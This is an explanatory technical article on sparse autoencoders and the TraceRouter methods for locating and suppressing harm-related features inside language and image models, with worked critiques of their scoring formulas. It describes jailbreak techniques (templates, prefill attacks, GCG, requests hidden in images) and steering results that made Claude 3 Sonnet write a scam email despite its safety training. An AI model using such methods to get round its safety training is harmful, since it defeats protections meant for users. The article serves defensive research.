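# Tracing harmful content through the layers of large AI models with sparse autoencoders and feature influence scores

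## How models represent meaning and how sparse autoencoders read it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Some of them study harmful content, such as violent images or instructions for making a poison. They look for the place inside a large model where the harmful meaning first becomes visible, try to follow its effect through the later stages of the computation, and then change the parts that carry it. The fullest example is the method in *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was applied to both language models and image generators. *TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) later kept the search and replaced the final step. Both versions depend on a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a short list of features, many of which a person can recognise.

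### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which receives the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the activations for one token form a vector, typically with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

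Most current language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens that token can draw on and mixes in their information in those proportions, so in "bomb shelter" the numbers representing "shelter" come to depend on "bomb". The weights form the attention matrix, a table with a row and a column for each token. TraceRouter uses this matrix to choose the layer where its search begins. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately.

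Each part adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, without overwriting what came before. The vector at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Tracing is possible because something written at layer 3 can still be there at layer 20, but it is hard because a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution, or supply the same information again after someone has removed it.

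This literature uses the word "neuron" in two ways. Shi and colleagues use it for one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, which is the plain sense of the word. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use it only for the hidden units inside the MLP, which are better called MLP neurons. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

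TraceRouter covers three kinds of model, which Shi and colleagues group together as large foundation models. Language models such as LLaMA3-8B-Instruct take text and produce text. Image-reading language models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B first pass a picture through a visual encoder, which turns it into vectors that the language part processes along with the text, so an attacker can hide a forbidden request in a picture of words. Text-to-image models take text and produce pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text encoder of 12 transformer layers turns the prompt into vectors, and a separate image network uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture. Shi and colleagues search only the text encoder for the layer where harm first appears, so a harmful concept found there is part of how the model encodes the prompt, before any picture exists.

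### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

A harmful concept often has no single neuron that stands for it. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they fire in several unrelated contexts, and the usual explanation is superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set out the reasoning in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model that gives each concept a direction, rather than a neuron, can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons. These concepts interfere with each other, and the interference stays tolerable only while few of them are active at once.

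Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Cooking raises only neuron 1, violence raises only neuron 2, and each unit of chess raises neuron 1 by 0.6 and neuron 2 by 0.8. A passage about chess, at strength 2, raises neuron 1 by 1.2 and neuron 2 by 1.6. Someone looking only at neuron 2 would mistake the passage for a violent one.

Superposition is a hypothesis, and it drew criticism in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own founding examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined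 both what makes MLP neurons fire and what they add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

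Some pushback comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more MLP neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. But this counts how many neurons take part, not how many meanings each one has.

The dispute is mostly about MLP neurons, and its results don't necessarily apply to the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues saw little reason to expect concepts to correspond to single coordinates. This matters for TraceRouter, which uses an autoencoder at one layer and plain coordinates in the layers after it.

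### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, and only a few are active at a time, then it should be possible to recover them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to write each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and fᵢ is the strength of that direction on this input. One unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and its strength, is a feature. The number of features normally exceeds the number of neurons, often by a lot.

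The network has two halves. The encoder computes the strengths: for each feature it takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds everything up to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here the directions have length 1. The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and the sum of strengths is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. If λ is too large, the autoencoder loses information.

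The toy layer illustrates the trade-off. Let b = (0.1, 0.1), and let the learned directions be cookery (1, 0), violence (0, 1) and chess (0.6, 0.8). The activation to explain is x = (1.4, 1.7), and subtracting b leaves (1.3, 1.6).

| Account of the activation | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cookery 1.3 and violence 1.6 | (1.400, 1.700) | 0 | 2.90 | 0.290 |
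| chess 2.06 | (1.336, 1.748) | 0.0064 | 2.06 | 0.212 |

The two-feature account is exact, but the one-feature account has a lower loss, so training favours it. That result is right for a passage about chess but wrong for one that actually combines cookery and violence, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

TraceRouter uses a variant called the Top-K autoencoder, which Shu and colleagues credit to Gao and colleagues (2025). It keeps the K largest strengths on each input and sets the others to zero, instead of penalising strengths. If the encoder in the toy layer measures how far (1.3, 1.6) points along each direction, it gets 1.3 for cookery, 1.6 for violence and 2.06 for chess, and with K = 1 it keeps only chess. Since the cut-off guarantees sparsity, the loss needs no penalty, and Shi and colleagues train on reconstruction error alone. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the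 design, although that autoencoder uses the penalty. Shi and colleagues' autoencoder is small, with 3,072 features, four for each of 768 neurons. The largest autoencoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A larger autoencoder can split a concept into narrower features. A single San Francisco feature in that paper's smallest autoencoder corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

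### How a feature gets its name

Training produces directions without labels. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from sample texts, then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other texts. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The results were mixed for the first five features in one layer of a small model. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. A description about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions by a subject or object scored −0.11, so it was no use for predicting the feature's strength.

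A feature's label is most reliable when the feature fires strongly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations for each of several features. Strong activations fitted the labels well, while weak ones tended towards related things. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires faintly for other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to check whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, so a feature labelled "violence" may miss a good deal of violence.

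### Ablation, steering and the Claude 3 Sonnet features

A name based on inputs describes when a feature fires, so researchers have to intervene on the feature to learn what it does. In ablation, they remove the contribution of a feature or neuron, usually by setting it to zero, and record what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. Templeton and colleagues steered by holding a feature at a chosen value. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

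Their May 2024 study was also an early demonstration that a commercial model has features related to harm and that changing them changes its behaviour. They found features for security flaws in code, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, secrecy and deception. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum led the model to write a memory bug that it otherwise avoided. Steering the scam-email feature could make it write a scam email despite its safety training. But when the model refused a request to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one that fires on texts about drugs, theft, slurs and violence. So a feature that fires on harmful content may be helping the model to refuse.

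Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also wrote that their work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. The steering results show only that a feature can produce a behaviour when forced to several times its natural maximum, and leave open whether it does so at ordinary strengths.

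### Jailbreaks and the defence success rate

Since then, researchers have mostly tested work on harmful features against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fixed template. Prefill attacks supply the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Automated attacks such as GCG use the model's gradients to search for text that stops it from refusing.

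The usual score is the defence success rate (DSR), the share of harmful test inputs on which the model does not produce harmful output. For the text models, Shi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 judge the answers, with people checking unclear cases. For pictures, they used detection software such as NudeNet. The DSR can also be measured on a model with no defence added. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct alone scores 98% against templates, 41% against prefill attacks and 2% against the two combined. Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone scores 82.2% on a standard set of nudity prompts and 1.3% on a set of adversarial ones. A DSR therefore means little without the name of the attack and the score of the unprotected model. A model can also score well by refusing everything, so Shi and colleagues also report accuracy on ordinary tasks and the rate of needless refusals.

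### From a visible concept to a cause

A high score after an intervention shows that the intervention had an effect. It is harder to establish that the researchers found the parts responsible, because the features most active on an input need not be the ones that produce the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The California feature was among the five whose ablation most affected the answer, Sacramento, but it ranked only 97th by activation strength. Of the ten most active features, three were among the ten with the largest ablation effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also makes the general point that a score computed from observed activations ranks features without measuring how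 much the output would change under a given edit.

When a sparse autoencoder reveals a harmful concept at one layer, two questions remain that are easily confused. The first is whether researchers can trace the concept's effect to the output through later layers, which may cancel it, copy it or use it to produce a refusal. The second is whether such a trace would show what caused the output.

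## Finding the layer and the features where harmful content first appears

TraceRouter, which Shi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works in three stages called discover, trace and disconnect. The first selects one layer and a small set of features in it, the second follows the effect of those features into later layers, and the third weakens the traced neurons. TraceRouter++ differs mainly in the third stage, where it shifts the traced neurons towards the values they take on harmless prompts.

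The rest of the procedure depends on the first stage. If the chosen features respond to vivid adjectives rather than to harm, the second stage will trace the effect of vivid adjectives. Most of the evidence for the first stage is indirect, because it comes from the defence success rate (DSR) measured at the end of the whole procedure. In the conference's lay summary, Shi and colleagues describe TraceRouter as a research-stage method whose results need broader replication.

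### Scoring layers by their attention

The token vector for a word such as "bloody" already carries the word's meaning before layer 1. The model still has to combine the words into a phrase, for example to represent that the knife is bloody. Since only attention moves information between tokens, Shi and colleagues look for the first sign of harmful meaning in the attention matrix. They need pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. An invented example is "a bloody knife on a table" and "a clean knife on a table". In the harmful prompt, they mark a sensitive modifier ("bloody") and a target noun ("knife").

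Sensitive attention (SA) is the average attention weight between modifier and noun at layer l of prompt P:

SA(P, l) = (1 / |S||N|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ(l)

Here i runs over the set S of modifier tokens and j over the set N of noun tokens. Ā(l) is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over the layer's heads, its parallel copies of the attention step. When there is only one modifier token and one noun token, SA is a single entry of that matrix.

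SA could also rise because a changed word has disturbed attention everywhere. Contextual disturbance (CD) measures that background effect:

CD(l) = (1 / |U|) Σₜ ‖Âₜ(harmful) − Âₜ(harmless)‖₁

U is the set of unrelated tokens, here "a", "on", "a" and "table". Âₜ is token t's row of the attention matrix, scaled to sum to 1. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the row for "table" is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in one prompt and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in the other, the distance is 0.2.

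The sensitivity score (SS) is the average of SA − CD over all prompt pairs. Shi and colleagues define the onset layer as the first local peak of SS, which is the earliest layer that scores higher than both its neighbours. In TraceRouter++ they add that the peak should be prominent and above the background level, but they give no number for either.

These invented scores show how much depends on the rule:

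| Layer | SA | CD | SS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first local peak is at layer 3, and the highest peak is at layer 5. A fixed threshold of 0.05 would give layer 2.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Shi and colleagues find that harmful content first appears at layer 3. Only TraceRouter++ states explicitly that this is the third of the text encoder's 12 blocks, not a layer of the image network.

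### Is the peak about harm?

Shi and colleagues compute SA from the harmful prompt alone, without subtracting the corresponding value for the harmless prompt. But "clean" may be tied to "knife" just as strongly as "bloody" is, because a text encoder has to attach adjectives to nouns whatever they mean. CD cannot correct for this, since it covers only the unrelated tokens. So the first peak might mark the layer where the encoder combines adjectives with nouns in general. An obvious control would be to compute the same score for two harmless prompts, such as "a wooden knife" against "a clean knife", but neither paper reports one.

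In the first paper, Shi and colleagues checked the stability of SS by repeating the measurement with five groups of harmful prompts and computing the coefficient of variation at each layer (the spread between groups divided by the mean). It was lowest at layer 3 (0.0232), compared with 0.0285 at layer 1 and 0.0451 at layer 10. The score at layer 3 therefore depends very little on which harmful prompts they use, but a layer that handled adjectives in general would probably be just as stable.

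The formula also has a problem with word order. By the usual convention, row i of an attention matrix holds the weights that token i gives to the other tokens, and the row scaling in CD fits that convention. In LLaMA, Mistral and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Most English adjectives come before their nouns, so the entry in the row for "bloody" and the column for "knife" is zero at every layer. Under this convention, SA is zero and SS equals −CD. The scores in the table above would then be −0.06, −0.07, −0.08, −0.09, −0.08, −0.10, and the first local peak would move from layer 3 to layer 5.

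Swapping the two indices would fix the formula. The entry would then be the weight that "knife" gives to "bloody", which matches the flow of information from "bloody" to "knife". Shi and colleagues may well have computed this, since they describe attention as running from the modifier to the noun, which can be read as describing that flow. But the written definition in both papers has the indices in the other order, so anyone trying to reproduce the onset layer would need the code to check which order was used.

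Two smaller issues also affect the score. SA ranges from 0 to 1 and CD from 0 to 2, and the definition doesn't put them on a common scale, so a large disturbance can determine where the peaks fall. CD also compares the two prompts token by token. If the harmful modifier takes three tokens and the harmless one takes one, every later position shifts, and CD compares the wrong rows unless someone realigns them. Shi and colleagues don't describe doing this.

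More seriously, many harmful requests have no obvious modifier and noun. One test prompt in TraceRouter++ asks for code that "illegally accesses and manipulates confidential data". The harm lies in the verbs and the adverb, and the only adjective, "confidential", is harmless in most contexts. "How do I make a bomb?" has no adjective. Attacks that hide a request in a picture are harder still, because the forbidden words reach the language model as pieces of an image. Shi and colleagues report results for all these kinds of input, but they explain the choice of tokens only in general terms, as modifiers and nouns.

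### The two comparisons of selection rules

Both papers compare the first local peak with the layer that has the highest SS and with a layer chosen by a fixed threshold. The table gives the DSR in per cent. The first paper doesn't say which model it used for this comparison, but the 99.20% matches the paper's result for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on nudity prompts.

| Model and method | No defence | First local peak | Highest peak | Fixed threshold |
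|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TraceRouter | 82.2 | 99.20 | 63.69 | 63.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TraceRouter++ | 82.2 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, TraceRouter++ | 63.2 | 99.5 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TraceRouter++ | 49.0 | 99.4 | 78.4 | 74.4 |

In the first paper, the model produced nudity more often when the defence used the highest peak as its starting point than when there was no defence. Shi and colleagues concluded that the first local peak is a "causal bottleneck", a point that harmful meaning has to pass before it spreads. The second paper undermines that conclusion for this model, because using the highest peak there gives a DSR of 98.3%, only one point below the preferred rule.

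The two methods differ mainly in their third stage, so much of the 35.5-point gap in the first paper probably came from the damage its cruder final step does when it acts on badly chosen neurons. If harm had to pass through layer 3 in a form that was inaccessible later, a gentler final step should not have made the later starting point work.

The results on the language models support the rule better. The first local peak beats the highest peak by 14.7 points on LLaMA3 and 21.0 on LLaVA, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points over five runs. But starting earlier also normally means changing more neurons overall, because TraceRouter++ selects a fixed number in every layer after the onset. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of finding where harm begins from the benefit of a larger intervention.

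Neither paper reports the layers selected under the rival rules. Testing every possible starting layer while changing the same number of neurons each time would distinguish between the two explanations. The preparation would take little time, since training the autoencoder and tracing the neurons together take 7.34 seconds in TraceRouter++.

### Choosing a layer by its effect on the output

Other researchers choose a layer by how intervening there affects the output. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, built a defence from publicly available sparse autoencoders. They started at the middle layer of each model, tried the layer on either side, and kept whichever best balanced safety and ordinary ability on validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was layer 17 of 32. Only one autoencoder was available for one of their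 four models, so they could not compare layers there. Their procedure finds a layer where an intervention works, which need not be the layer where harm begins.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, go further and choose a layer separately for every token. For each layer l they compute

sₗ = ∇J · hₗ

where hₗ is the token's activation vector at that layer, J is the log-probability the model gives to the next token, and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to hₗ. The score is a first-order estimate of how much J would fall if someone set the whole vector to zero. With h = (2, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), the score is 0.5, which corresponds to a drop of about 39% in the token's probability. Zeng and colleagues then subtract the mean of the scores over layers, divide by their standard deviation and take the layer with the highest result. They give the rescaling as a guard against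 differences in gradient size between layers, but it has no effect on the choice, because it applies the same shift and the same division to every layer's score for that token.

Zeng and colleagues train one autoencoder on the vectors selected this way from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With 64 active features, replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's version lowered the model's next-token error by 0.20, whereas an ordinary Top-K autoencoder at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. They attribute the gain to the choice of vectors. However, the selection uses the correct next token, even at test time. They point out that the selected vector depends only on earlier text, but the choice among vectors still carries some information about that token.

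Their method concerns prediction in general, not harm specifically. The layer that matters most can differ from one token to the next, which makes it harder to identify a single onset layer. A version for harm would need to replace the next token with another target, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The definition allows this, though their main experiments use only the next token.

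### Ranking features by frequency and strength

Once they have a layer, Shi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on its activations and look for features that respond to harmful prompts. They score each feature m with a weighted frequency score (WFS):

WFS(m) = f(m) · μ(m)

f is how often the feature fires and μ is its mean strength. They compute the score once on harmful prompts and once on harmless ones, and rank features by the difference:

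ΔWFS(m) = WFS(m, harmful) − WFS(m, harmless)

If μ is the feature's mean strength over the cases in which it fires, then WFS is its mean strength over all cases. The autoencoder's strengths are never negative, so the feature's strength is zero whenever it doesn't fire, and the overall mean is f · μ, where f is the share of cases in which it fires. ΔWFS is therefore the difference between two such means, and counting how often the feature fires adds no further information.

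Neither paper states whether μ covers only the active cases. Shi and colleagues define it that way for neurons in the tracing stage, so it's the natural reading here too. If μ is instead the mean over all cases, the frequency enters twice and the score favours features that fire often. Three invented features show the difference:

| Feature | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | ΔWFS, μ over active cases | ΔWFS, μ over all cases |
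|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and specific | fires on 10%, strength 20 | never fires | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Common, partly specific | fires on 80%, strength 2 | fires on 40%, strength 1 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| Always on | fires on 100%, strength 12 | fires on 100%, strength 9.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

The two readings rank the first two features in opposite orders. The third feature ranks highest on both, although it fires on every prompt and may reflect something as simple as sentence length. Shi and colleagues write that taking the difference ensures the selected features respond to harmful meaning and not to general patterns of language. A difference of averages can't ensure that, because it favours features with large strengths and doesn't account for how much a feature varies within each group of prompts.

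Assogba and colleagues tested a similar ranking, and it worked badly. Their own method compares each harmful request alone with the same request inside a jailbreak. They measure how each feature's average strength on the words of the request changes between the two versions. They drop features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, as these probably reflect the format of the jailbreak. They then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, corrected for testing tens of thousands of features at once, to keep features that shift consistently in one direction. They rank the remaining features by the median change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

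When Assogba and colleagues ranked features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the size of the average change alone, the balance between safety and ordinary ability became substantially worse. When they also averaged over whole prompts instead of the matching words, the model's fluency and its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU collapsed. This last variant is close to ΔWFS in form, but Assogba and colleagues steer the selected features directly, whereas Shi and colleagues use them only to find neurons. Features with little connection to harm might do less damage when they are used only to find neurons.

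### How many features to keep

To decide how many features to keep, Shi and colleagues sort them by score and look for an elbow, the point just before the curve drops sharply. The number of features up to that point is K. They draw the curve from WFS on harmful prompts, but then select the top K by ΔWFS. A feature that responds strongly to every kind of prompt can therefore help to set K even if it never makes the final list. (One caption in TraceRouter++ calls the score "Wasserstein feature scoring", apparently a slip, since the text describes the same weighted frequency score as before.)

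In TraceRouter++, Shi and colleagues test the elbow by halving and doubling K. The last column gives the FID, a distance between two collections of pictures. A lower FID means the defence changes ordinary pictures less.

| Features kept | LLaMA3 DSR | LLaVA DSR | Stable Diffusion DSR | Stable Diffusion FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/2 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 96.3 | 5.74 |
| K | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 8.62 |
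| 2K | 99.2 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 12.92 |

Setting K at the elbow works well for safety. Halving K lowers the DSR on LLaVA by 17.8 points, so the lower-ranked half of the features matters. Doubling K also lowers it, by 3.6 points, which is harder to explain if the extra features are merely weaker signs of the same harm. They may lead the method to neurons with other functions. The changes in FID fit this explanation, since each doubling of K disturbs ordinary images more.

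The algorithm uses the letter K for both the number of features and the number of neurons it selects in each later layer. If both numbers share one value, the test also changes the size of the intervention, so the results are weaker evidence about the features themselves.

The width of the autoencoder also matters, but the two papers' results differ on how much. In the first, Shi and colleagues give the width as four features per neuron, yet their robustness test covers widths of 16 to 128 and finds almost no effect, with DSR between 98.8% and 99.2%. In the second, they test widths of two, four, six and eight. On Stable Diffusion, a width of four gives 99.3%, while the others give between 88.1% and 89.8%. On LLaVA, four beats the next best width by 17.4 points. They write that they retuned the width for the new final step, which may partly explain the difference. Still, if the method reliably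 found the features that represent harm, a modest change in width shouldn't matter so much.

### What makes a feature "harmful"

A feature can be connected with harm in at least four ways: through the topic, the request, the intent or the output. For example, a history of the use of nerve agents has a harmful topic but is not a harmful request, while a question about how to make one has a harmful topic and is a harmful request. A student and a terrorist might ask that question in identical words, so no feature of the prompt could distinguish their intents without more context. The output is harmful only if the model gives usable instructions.

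ΔWFS picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful set asks about weapons and the harmless set asks about cooking, features for the topic of weapons will score well, as will features for any difference in style. Isolating the harmful request would require pairs of prompts on the same topic, such as one asking how nerve agents work and another asking how to make one at home. Shi and colleagues don't describe how closely they matched their prompts for the language models. They also show little of what the selected features respond to, apart from a "nudity" feature at the root of one diagram.

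The distinction between a harmful topic and a harmful output matters less for an image generator, because a prompt that mentions nudity usually leads to a nude picture. When a language model refuses a dangerous request, the topic is harmful but the output is not. A feature that helps the model recognise such a request and refuse it would also get a high ΔWFS.

Results on XSTest indirectly suggest that the method does more than react to alarming words. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. TraceRouter++ raised the rate of needless refusals on this set from 3.2% to 3.5% for LLaMA3 and from 1.2% to 2.3% for Mistral. Features that only detected violent words would probably have caused a larger rise. But the result depends on all three stages of the method, so it's only weak evidence about the features.

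*SAFER* (2025) checks the meaning of features directly. It applies sparse autoencoders to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It first finds the features whose strength differs most between preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rates each feature's relevance to safety, and the method keeps only features with the top rating of 5. Because it compares answers, the method comes closer to identifying harm in the output. The rating also removes features that differ for reasons unrelated to safety, a check that ΔWFS lacks. However, the method depends on labels, and a feature can matter for safety without having a label that shows it.

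Assogba and colleagues list the 25 highest-ranked features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and few of the labels have an obvious link to harm. The top feature's label concerns freedom of speech and assembly. Other labels refer to music artists, healthy drinks, Java classes for input and output, and the German word "aus", and four features have no description.

The ranking shows which features change most when a harmful request is placed inside a jailbreak prompt, so it is not a list of the model's harmful features. The request is the same on both sides of the comparison, so its topic largely cancels out. Some of the odd labels may also be inaccurate. When Assogba and colleagues looked at the texts that activate the music feature, many of them mentioned dangerous behaviour or other sensitive subjects. And 21 of the 25 features have nearly equal average strengths on the plain requests, between 10.7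 and 11.2, which may mean that they are barely active, and labels are least reliable for weak activations.

The selected features are still useful as a group. Assogba and colleagues used them in a defence that raised Llama's safety score from 67.5 to 74.1 while losing at most ten points on any of three measures of ordinary ability. Steering with the average difference in raw activations gave no improvement under the same limit. Good results often required tens to hundreds of features. The researchers also show that, for fixed settings, changing the chosen features is mathematically the same as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. The effect comes from that combined vector, so the label of any single feature may explain very little of it.

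All 25 features became weaker inside the jailbreaks, and only six fired at all. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request would activate. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for a ranking like ΔWFS, because the features that respond most strongly to plain harmful requests could be inactive when an attack succeeds. TraceRouter changes a fixed set of neurons on every input, whether or not the features fire. But if the prompts used for tracing are plain requests, it may not find the neurons that a jailbroken request depends on.

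## The feature influence score, step by step

The first stage of TraceRouter identifies an onset layer and a short list of features in it. The second stage finds the neurons in later layers that respond to those features, without training more autoencoders. Shi and colleagues convert the features back into neurons of the onset layer, set those neurons to zero, and measure how much each later neuron changes. The feature influence score (FIS) multiplies that change by a measure of how active the later neuron normally is.

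### From features back to neurons

A feature's direction shows how much it adds to each neuron in the onset layer. With the directions as the columns of the decoder matrix W, Shi and colleagues write the projection as

z = W · M

where M stands for the selected features. The neurons with the largest absolute values in z become the source neurons. Taking absolute values makes sense here, because a feature can also act on a neuron by lowering it.

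The notation is somewhat ambiguous because Shi and colleagues introduce M as a set, and a matrix can't multiply a set. The simplest reading is that M is a vector with a 1 for each selected feature, so z is the sum of their directions. Features can then cancel each other out. For example, if a layer has two neurons and the two selected features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the sum is (1.6, 0). Neuron 2 looks irrelevant even though each feature has a weight of magnitude 0.6 on it. Ranking the neurons separately for each feature would avoid this.

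The same two directions show a more basic difficulty. Suppose the first feature represents violence and the second surgery, and ΔWFS has selected only the violence feature. That feature's larger weight is on neuron 1, so neuron 1 becomes the source. The table compares zeroing that neuron with removing the violence feature.

| What the layer represents | Activation | Neuron 1 set to zero | Violence feature removed |
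|---|---|---|---|
| Violence at strength 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| Surgery at strength 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Both at strength 1 | (1.6, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes 64% of the squared length of both the violence and surgery features, so part of the violence feature remains and the surgery feature is damaged equally. When both features are present, it removes everything. Removing the violence feature itself leaves surgery intact. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) ablates features this way, by subtracting the feature's strength times its direction from the residual stream.

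The projection therefore undoes part of the separation the autoencoder was meant to provide. Shi and colleagues could instead have traced the effect of subtracting the features, with the same number of runs.

In a real layer, a direction spreads over many more neurons. If a feature's weight were spread evenly over 768 neurons, any 20 of them would hold only 2.6% of its squared length. Real directions are less even, so the top 20 hold more. Still, zeroing a few source neurons may leave most of a harmful feature intact while removing a little of every other feature that uses those neurons.

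This would matter little if single neurons already had clear meanings. The result of Arora and colleagues suggests that they do, but it concerns MLP neurons. The autoencoder takes 768 neurons as input, the width of the residual stream in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so at least in that model the source neurons appear to be residual stream coordinates.

### Two runs and one score

For each prompt in the tracing set, Shi and colleagues run the model twice. The first run is normal, and they store the activation a of every neuron in the layers after the onset. In the second run they set the source neurons to zero at the onset layer, leave the layer's other neurons as they were, and let the computation continue. They store the new activations, â. Each later neuron m then gets the score

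FIS(m) = f(m) · μ(m) · Δ(m)

with

- f = P(a > 0), the share of cases in which the neuron is positive in the normal run
- μ = E[a | a > 0], its mean value in those cases
- Δ = E|a − â|, the average size of its change between the two runs

The traced path includes the K highest-scoring neurons from every later layer. The third stage will modify these neurons and the source neurons.

The procedure takes little compute, because two runs per prompt are enough for any number of later neurons. Tracing took 0.09 of the 7.34 seconds of preparation in TraceRouter++. The unmodified model needed about 27.5 milliseconds per output token in the same timing test, so only a few runs would fit in 0.09 seconds. The tracing set was probably small, unless the 0.09 seconds excludes the runs.

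A neuron has a separate value at every token, and Shi and colleagues don't say which tokens they average over. The choice can change the scores a lot, because many language models have a few "massive activations". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the term when the largest value in a layer exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. In Llama 3 8B, the marker that opens every input always has them, according to *House of Cards* (2024). If a neuron's value is 200 at that marker and 0.1 at the other 19 tokens of a prompt, its mean is about 10 with the marker included and 0.1 without it. Including the marker could rank this neuron above another whose change is many times larger.

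### What the formula reduces to

As in the WFS, the first two factors combine into one. Because neurons, unlike the autoencoder's features, can be negative, the product is the mean of the positive part:

f · μ = P(a > 0) · E[a | a > 0] = E[max(a, 0)]

For example, if a neuron takes the values 3, 1, −2 and −4, then f is 0.5 and μ is 2, so the product is 1. Replacing the negative values with zero gives 3, 1, 0 and 0, whose mean is also 1. The score is therefore

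FIS = E[max(a, 0)] · E|a − â|

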